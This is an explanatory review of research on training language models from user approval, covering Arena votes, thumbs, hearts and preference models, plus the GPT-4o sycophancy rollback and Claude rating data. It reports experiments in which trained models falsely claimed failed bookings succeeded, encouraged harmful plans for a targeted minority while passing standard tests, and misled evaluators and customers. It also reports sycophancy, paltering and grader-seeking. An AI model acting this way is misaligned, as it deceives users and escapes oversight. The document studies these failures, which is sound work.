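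Voters' tastes differ widely. For a voter with average tastes, adding a table raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, but an estimated 42% of users would rather not have one. A single ranking rewards models for suiting the average voter, even when many users want the opposite.

Arena has introduced corrections for style and later for sentiment. The usual way to correct for style is to add its effect to the Bradley-Terry formula:

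$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\bigr).$$

Here $s$ measures a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is how much voters favour it across all comparisons. The score $r$ then estimates how well a model would do against rivals that wrote in the same style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that controlling for length substantially changes the models' ranking.

This correction can remove deserved credit from a model whose answers are longer because they explain more. It also corrects only for the features someone thought to include. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias in a preference model redirects optimisation towards other biases, because preference models rely on several related features. A developer who removes the reward for length may get more bold type or more praise instead.

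In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was competing on Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same questions. The Arena version's answers were longer in at least 97% of cases and more enthusiastic in at least 95%. They also used more bold and italic text and engaged more actively with the user. The comparison doesn't show why the versions differed, but Arena's voters reward longer answers and more formatting.

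### Preference models can exaggerate people's tastes

A preference model learns from limited data which features of an answer people prefer, and it may rely too much on easily detected ones such as length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Preference models scored the version with more of the feature higher in over 60% of cases, and by the paper's measure their preferences didn't match people's about 40% of the time. A preference model can therefore amplify a slight tendency in its training data.

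*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often preference models that had scored the right answer higher switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. Skywork-Qwen-8B, a publicly available model, switched in 20% to 37% of cases, depending on the test, and a smaller model from the same family switched in 34% to 60%. The researchers then removed the part of each model's internal representation that separates agreement from disagreement. This cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's highest rate from 37% to 16%, but raised another model's rate on mathematics questions from 76% to 89%.

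Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma chose between answers using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A preference model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Gemma may have learned this preference from human writing or from its earlier training.

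### Selecting answers that take over the user's judgement

A pleasing answer can harm someone in ways other than agreeing with a false claim. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested whether a preference model rewards answers that take over the user's judgement by confirming a distorted belief, giving a moral verdict for the user or telling them what to do in a personal matter.

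Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited such an answer, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then answered each one ten times under instructions that encouraged it to take over. The researchers ranked the conversations by how often it did so and kept 360 of the highest-ranked.

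Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 prompts, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer took over the user's judgement. The researchers used a standard preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to select answers by best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32. For comparison, they used two artificial selectors, one that chose an answer that took over whenever there was one and one that always avoided such answers.

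Selecting with the standard preference model did not change the rate of such answers much. The model may still have scored these answers higher on some prompts and lower on others, with the effects roughly cancelling out in the average. The result means that training for harmlessness had not made the preference model score such answers consistently lower.

The paper gives examples in which the answer that took over the user's decision scored higher. In one, an exhausted user with a deadline hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to decide what to do. Both answers advise eating before returning to the report. The first, which gives orders, scored 0.84, and the second, which adds that the user knows their own situation best, scored −0.14. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference predicts that people would choose the first answer about 73% of the time.

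The first answer is not clearly worse, since the user asked for a decision, the advice is sensible and little is at stake. In another example, a father going through a divorce asks how to handle his crying daughter that evening. The answer that supposedly took over scored higher, but it also pressed him to find therapists for both of them. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes classified answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

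Users' raw ratings look more worrying. The same paper found above-average thumbs-up rates in real conversations where the assistant risked taking over the user's judgement. One likely reason for the difference is that the preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as users' approval, which may have offset some of the appeal of a decisive or flattering answer. A company that trained directly on thumbs data would lose that protection.

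Grateful users or easy topics can also raise a thumbs-up rate. Best-of-N sampling controls for this by comparing answers to the same message, but it can only choose from what Sonnet 4.5 wrote. If that model seldom wrote extreme answers, there were few to select. Sampling 32 answers is also light optimisation, and some harms appear only under heavier selection.

The synthetic prompts can't show how often preference models reward such answers in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts unusually likely to produce them. Claude models also wrote the prompts, the answers and the verdicts, so they may have shared blind spots. Because no real person received the advice, the experiment can't show whether the exhausted user would later have been glad of the orders or whether the father would have come to distrust his own judgement.

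### Paid raters and users err for different reasons

The paid raters in the misconception experiment did not believe the misconceptions they read about, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. When they chose a false paragraph, they had no belief of their own to protect, so they probably found it convincing. Hosking and colleagues' raters also had nothing to gain from believing a confident answer, but checking facts takes effort, and judging an answer by its tone is easier.

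Paid raters may also have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that they must pick a response even when comparing two routine greetings, or two answers to a moral question they have never considered. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. These responses don't predict what people do, and the same person may answer differently another day. Some of this is noise that averages out, but a rater without an opinion may also judge by length or neat formatting.

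More time, better tools and relevant expertise should reduce these errors, but expertise reduced the preference for length only slightly in a dataset where experts and non-experts judged answers to the same questions. Findeis and colleagues found that experts favoured the longer answer by 30 to 32 points, non-experts by 37, and GPT-4, judging the same answers, by 38.

A user who holds a mistaken belief has reasons that a paid rater lacks to like an answer that agrees with it. They may be proud of the idea, have already acted on it or want to hear that a quarrel wasn't their fault. Access to a search engine won't remove those motives. But the user also knows what they wanted, which a paid rater has to guess, and can sometimes try the answer out.

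The dataset comparison hints at this difference. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap in favour of agreement grew from 8 to 16 points among Arena's voters, who had asked their own questions, but shrank from 12.5 to 3 points among hh-rlhf's paid raters, who were playing the part of the user. This is consistent with people wanting agreement most when a question matters to them personally, while outsiders become more careful as the stakes rise.

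But the two datasets contain different questions and answers, and Arena has more users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. Many Arena visitors may also be testing models rather than seeking help. A cleaner experiment would have the person who asked and a paid stranger judge the same pairs of answers. If the asker chose unwarranted agreement more often, the difference would measure the effect of having a stake in the answer.

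## What happens when models are trained on user approval

Preference data shows which answers people choose, but not how using those choices as a reward changes a model. To find out, researchers have trained models on approval and examined their behaviour. Most of these experiments used simulated users or preference models, but Meta has also trained an assistant on the reactions of real users.

### Training on simulated thumbs

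In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly before it was trained on the ratings. It is far weaker than today's assistants.

In each round of training, the model held conversations of only one or two turns with simulated users, who rated them. Another copy of Llama played most of these users. The team marked the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then updated the model with KTO, which needs only one such label per answer. They repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

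The team chose four settings where they expected problems. In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of answers that supported them. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to do it. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme.

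In the booking conversations, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a poor rating when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In the advice conversations, users were undecided about a risky act, such as trying their first cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and so rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

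These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. KTO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and at first the model wrote almost nothing harmful, so training must have built on small differences between acceptable answers. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B, also became harmful.

### Why 2% of users was enough

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most rewarded sound advice. The rest, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful plans. Even when this second group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else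 distinguished the two groups.

Even such a small group matters, because a model can raise its average rating by treating that group differently. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Persuadable users give encouragement a thumbs-up and sound advice a thumbs-down, and the other 98% do the reverse. A model that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that gives everyone sound advice averages +0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it prefers averages +1. It gains only 0.04 over sound advice for everyone, but it loses no approval from the other 98%. If the persuadable group were smaller, the model would have fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive would remain.

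*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few users can make a model spread false information to other users by giving it a small amount of malicious feedback. In the therapy experiment, by contrast, no users were malicious, and the harm fell on the same people whose ratings had caused it.

Targeted harm is hard to detect. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and even the most harmful models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users in training were persuadable, the scores didn't change at all. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

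### Safety data and AI judges

The team tried two safeguards. The first was to mix examples from safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model learned to encourage harmful plans in the therapy conversations. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

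The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this judge, including one that followed written principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. The judges often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then talked more users out of booking. Discouraging a booking is harder to recognise as dishonest, because a sincere assistant might also mention bad weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful answers, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline conversations that the judge let through.

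Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the team asked a trained model to write out its thinking before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This isn't strong evidence that the model intended to manipulate users, because a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect what produces its answers.

### How much simulated users can show

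The main objection to this experiment is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. If they give a thumbs-up to encouragement, it isn't surprising that training produces encouragement. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic and that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. They reply that some real users probably do rate this way, and that training produced the behavior even when only 2% of the simulated users rated this way.

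This reply is most convincing for the booking conversations, where even users who aren't unusually gullible can be deceived if they can't see the error. Travellers who rate the chat when it ends do so before they reach the airport, where they might discover the problem. The therapy result depends on some real users rewarding encouragement of self-destructive plans, and nobody has measured how many do. It is plausible that such users exist, because Sharma, McCain and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates in real conversations where the assistant risked taking over the user's judgement.

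The simulation also made learning easier than it would be in a real product, because every simulated conversation received a rating. Real users seldom leave ratings, and the ones they leave are noisier. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines how well language models imitate people's reactions. The 2024 experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when models are trained on ratings that reward harm, and of which safeguards fail, but weak evidence of how often real ratings reward harm.

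### Wrong answers that convinced real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used automatic rewards for training but had people judge the results. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the reward came from a preference model trained on Arena votes, and another from one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments.

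In the programming task, the model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed each problem's two simplest tests. The team chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. This reward matched people's judgments better than full correctness did.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

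| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific preference model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

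After training, the model's wrong answers were more convincing. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model gave plausible statistics and consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed more of the full set of tests than the original model's programs did.

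Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up produced much of this result. Carroll had also co-led the study with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to the reading task. The training code cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The preference models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

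Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena version with full passages, a newer model and different prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

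Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. Their objection is also weaker for the programming task, where the training code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions.

The two results are compatible. In the original reading task, the model could seldom find the right answer and the preference model couldn't recognise it, so persuasion was the only way to increase the reward. When both had the full text, correct answers increased the reward more than persuasion did. Wen and colleagues ran an extra experiment that supports this explanation. When they rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people much less often. The danger is therefore greatest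 for questions where neither the model nor the person rating it can easily check the answer, which include much personal advice.

### Claims made without regard to truth

A model might mislead people because training has made its internal information about the facts less accurate, or because its statements no longer match that information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Machine Bullshit*, which uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true.

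The experiment used a simulated shop. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of product details. In the cheapest product's entry, the researchers marked the feature as present, marked it as absent or left it blank. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

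| What the table showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | Said so after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the experiment. Before training, the table therefore supported about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature, compared with about 39% afterwards. Evaluators were nevertheless more satisfied after training, and they gave over 80% of the answers the top rating.

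To find out whether the model still knew the facts, the team asked it multiple-choice questions about each product and recorded the probability $p$ it gave to the feature being present. They compared this with $y$, which was 1 if the assistant told the customer that the feature was present and 0 if it didn't. Their index of indifference to truth is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A model that always reports what it believes scores near 0, and one whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. (A model that always states the opposite of its beliefs also scores near 0, since it has to keep track of the truth to do so.) RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions hadn't become much less accurate, so the problem lay mostly in what it told customers.

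After RLHF, the assistant also did more *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Each instance reduced the value of the customer's purchase by nearly twice as much as before training. This evidence is weaker than the figures on product features, because an AI judge identified the paltering and people given the same task often disagreed with one another.

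The shop also made deception easy, because customers rated the assistant before finding out what they had bought, and the researchers tested claims about the cheapest product, where customers most wanted good news. On two broader sets of questions, misleading language increased much less, by roughly 4% to 10%.

### Training on real users' hearts

Han and colleagues are the best source on what happens with real users. They used the heart classifier described earlier, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

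| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The model learned to end conversations because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In some chats, the version with the heaviest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

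The 28% increase is small in absolute terms. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Over the same number of messages, the model said goodbye about 2,000 more times. Almost everyone who received these altered answers left no heart, and the experiment doesn't show whether they liked the change.

The model's tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart classifier mainly captured tone and distinguished poorly between factual and false answers. But changing a model's tone may also affect its accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Han and colleagues don't report whether the cheerful versions made more factual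 errors.

The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy an assistant are likely to leave hearts and to return. The team suspects that premature goodbyes could discourage users in the long run.

The side effects grew with the weight given to hearts. With the lighter weight, the team saw no repetitive goodbyes, and helpfulness fell by only 4%, compared with 16% for the heavier weight. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they hadn't tested this.

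### Why another team at Meta avoided thumbs as a reward

Nie and colleagues, who trained the AI characters used on Instagram and WhatsApp, decided that a classifier predicting users' thumbs ratings was unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and good wishes were common, so the classifier learned to favour flattery. The team compared this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

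Users also rarely gave a clarifying question a thumbs-up, even when it led to a good answer that they did reward. The classifier therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions, which may help explain why Han and colleagues' models asked fewer follow-up questions. An assistant that stops asking for clarification may answer a question the user didn't mean to ask, and the user may not notice.

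The classifier could also predict ratings without judging the answer. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, such as requests for images, so it could predict a rating by recognising the kind of conversation. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat.

The team also over-optimised for paid annotators' choices, its main reward. A preference model favoured the twelfth version of the characters over its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test, people used the characters 2.9% less. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

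### Learning from replies and from graders

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training directly on ordinary conversations instead of ratings, using what the user writes after each answer. Far more users write replies than leave ratings. But a reply, like an immediate rating, comes before the user knows how things turned out, so a user could still warmly thank the booking model for its false success.

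Training may teach a model particular habits, such as saying goodbye, or a general tendency to work out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested for the general tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents that gave different accounts of what the grader preferred, then checked whether the copies behaved differently. Later versions sided more with the grader. They broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader put more weight on finishing the task.

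That run trained o3 to be more capable, rather than to please users, so it doesn't show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have the same effect. If such training did, removing one bad behavior at a time would achieve little, because the model would look for other ways to satisfy the rater.

### Where the simulated and live results agree

In both kinds of study, approval rose while qualities that the raters couldn't see or didn't reward got worse. The simulated customers received false claims about bookings and products, and Meta's users received less helpful answers and unnecessary goodbyes. In each case, the model had learned whatever correlated with approval in its training data. Adding other rewards or filters limited these problems but didn't remove the incentive.

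The results with live users were much milder than those with simulated users. Meta's models had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, while the simulated users' ratings were usually the only reward. Most real users also don't reward harm. The researchers who used simulations chose situations in which approval and benefit conflicted.

But Han and colleagues measured safety as an average over fixed test prompts, and Williams and colleagues' targeted models passed similar tests. Meta's results therefore can't rule out harm to a small group of users. To check for such harm, a company would have to read its model's answers in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, especially those where approval rose most, which in Meta's test were role-play, relationship support and companionship.

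## What the records of deployed assistants show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how users rated an assistant in ordinary use. OpenAI described an update that users liked in testing but that the company withdrew within days. Anthropic analysed a year of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both records come from people with real needs, unlike most of the training experiments, but causes are harder to identify in these records than in the experiments.

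### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in a year, mainly changing its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among others. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

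OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April because of what it had seen in early use and user feedback. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

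Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which are fixed sets of prompts, and users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

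The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it counted some of the same ratings that the new reward was based on. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to get more of them in the test. If users like flattery, the training and the test will both favour it.

Later reporting suggests that the thumbs ratings may not have been the deciding metric. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation of the episode, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

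This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since its A/B tests also track how much people use each version. It matters because return visits cover every user, not just those who leave ratings. But if users return because they enjoy being flattered, a company that replaces thumbs ratings with return visits will still reward flattery.

### What OpenAI's account leaves uncertain

In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

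An invented example shows how changes that pass a test individually can fail it together. Suppose training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. With any one change the candid answer still leads by 0.6, and with any two by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Removing any one change would fix the problem, so it makes little sense to ask what share of it the thumbs ratings caused.

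OpenAI reported no comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs reward, which would have measured the reward's effect. It also didn't say how much weight the reward had, how many people took part in the A/B test or how large their preference was. Meta's experiment varied only the weight on predicted hearts, so it is better evidence that rewarding approval changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI's account is better evidence about safeguards, because it shows that a large developer's tests and user ratings can both miss a change that became obvious within days of release.

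OpenAI's two statements also leave unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models in general. The longer account of 2 May described the thumbs reward as an addition in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, for example to choose training examples.

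The episode also doesn't show how far a company should trust its testers. They were right this time, but OpenAI didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless. If that happens often, letting testers block a release will also stop good updates.

The harm the update did is uncertain too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, another summary of the *Times* investigation, reports nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A collection of cases can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it. The April update also can't explain all of the trouble, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries date one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people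 who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI's promise about feedback was less specific. In its first statement, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and its data policy allows it to train on conversations that users rate. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal advice that users come to regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold. The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study were satisfied after thirty years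 with help that had done them no measurable good.

### A year of ratings from Claude users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied whether users approve of conversations in which an assistant may be taking over their judgement. They looked for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, if a user with vague symptoms fears a rare disease, simply confirming the disease carries a severe risk, while mentioning more common causes and suggesting a doctor's visit carries none.

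The team first used a language model to measure how common these risks were in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They then applied the same method to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each kind of risk, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated interactions.

| What the assistant may distort | Severe risk, share of all conversations | Approval where the risk was moderate or severe | Approval where the user seemed to have been affected |
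|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The risks were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and users usually invited them by asking Claude whether they were in the wrong or what they should write. They rarely objected to the answer. Their above-average approval is not surprising, since Claude gave them what they asked for.

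The last column covers the rare conversations in which users' messages suggested an effect. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Others had adopted a conspiracy theory and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some of the second group had ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the belief.

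The table is weaker evidence than it seems that people approve of bad advice until they see what it does, because of how the classifier recognised cases. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs that someone had acted against their values often included regret, and people who express regret will naturally give low ratings. A user who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result would probably not have counted as a case. Similarly, someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" is likely to leave a thumbs-up.

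The figure for value judgements needs particular caution. In the larger sample, the team found no evidence that anyone had actually adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, so the rated cases may have been few or unclear.

The result for beliefs is still informative. A person who has accepted a falsehood has no reason to complain about its source, even much later. Users can correct a rating out of regret only if they notice that something went wrong and connect it with the assistant.

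### What the Claude ratings can't show

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, which is the main gap in this evidence. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative, Claude says yes, and she presses thumbs-up. She might have done the same for a more balanced answer. The analysis compares her conversation with the average for all rated conversations, some of which may have contained factual mistakes or misunderstood requests. Risky conversations could therefore have above-average approval only because they had fewer visible mistakes.

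Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But people who ask for a verdict on their partner may differ from others who discuss relationships, for example by being more upset or more grateful for any reply. The team's best-of-N experiment avoided this problem but tested a preference model rather than users.

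The ratings also apply to whole conversations. If someone spends an hour planning a funeral with Claude, and Claude tells them that their brother is toxic, a thumbs-up at the end may have nothing to do with that comment.

The ratings come from volunteers, who Anthropic says may not be typical of its users. It also says the ratings probably over-represent conversations that went very well or very badly. Even fewer users return to the same conversation to report what happened. If someone regrets a message but doesn't come back to say so, the data don't record that regret.

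Changes in who volunteers ratings can also produce a false trend. The share of rated conversations that were risky grew over the year, especially from about June 2025. One explanation the researchers consider is that Claude had become more capable, so fewer people were reporting basic errors. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 ratings concern such errors and 30 of the other 600 come from risky conversations, which is 3% of the total. If better models reduce the ratings about errors to 100, those 30 become 4.3% of the remaining 700, even though Claude's behaviour in risky conversations hasn't changed.

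Given these limits, the study is weak evidence that users *prefer* answers that distort their judgement, but much better evidence that they don't penalise them. A company that searched its thumbs-down ratings for conversations with such answers would find proportionally fewer of them than among all its ratings.

### Who leaves a rating

Researchers often state that 1% to 3% of users rate an assistant's answers, but the source of this figure is weak. Chang and colleagues took it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models with users' complaints. *DRIFT* didn't measure the figure, and the sentence that gives it cites only a 2024 blog post on the website of a company called Nebuly.

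*Reading Between the Lines*, a study of Google's chat tool for programmers, has the best measured figure for how often users rate responses. It covers about 6,300 conversations by 372 developers over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 messages in 120 conversations, which is roughly 2% of conversations and 0.6% of messages. The 2% figure falls within the familiar range, but that range is a percentage of users rather than conversations. Someone who rates one of their fifty conversations counts as a user who leaves feedback, even though they rated only 2% of their conversations.

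People report giving feedback far more often than the records show. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 76% of 526 respondents said they had used ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users may differ from Google's programmers, but not by enough to explain the gap. People who answer a survey about feedback are probably unusually willing to give it, and they may also overestimate how often they do.

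ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update. If 1% of them left one rating a week, OpenAI would receive five million ratings a week, but all of them would come from users who chose to leave one.

### Feedback in what users write

Many more users react in words than with ratings, by saying thanks, pointing out a mistake or rephrasing a question more clearly. Researchers call this implicit feedback because nobody asked for it. An AI classifier found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of the Google programmers' messages, over 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating.

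Most of these reactions are complaints. Among the programmers, about 7% of messages were negative and 1% positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) covers nearly 149,000 longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 of the conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Complaints can outnumber praise even when most answers are good, because users have to mention a problem to get it fixed but can leave without comment when they are satisfied.

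Estimates of how common such feedback is depend on what counts. The WildChat figures come to about 13% of conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing details, which are easy to overlook. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found only 36% of the feedback that people had found, and 39% of what it labelled as feedback was not feedback.

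Praise was a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more offensive than average. In the examples they read, some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. On Arena, where many visitors are testing the models, some used praise to coax a model into a harmful task. In WildChat, however, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests. A developer who rewarded all praised answers would therefore reward some that broke safety rules along with the good ones.

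Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback improves a model, first by training two small models with KTO to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. On WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, one model improved, but Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24.

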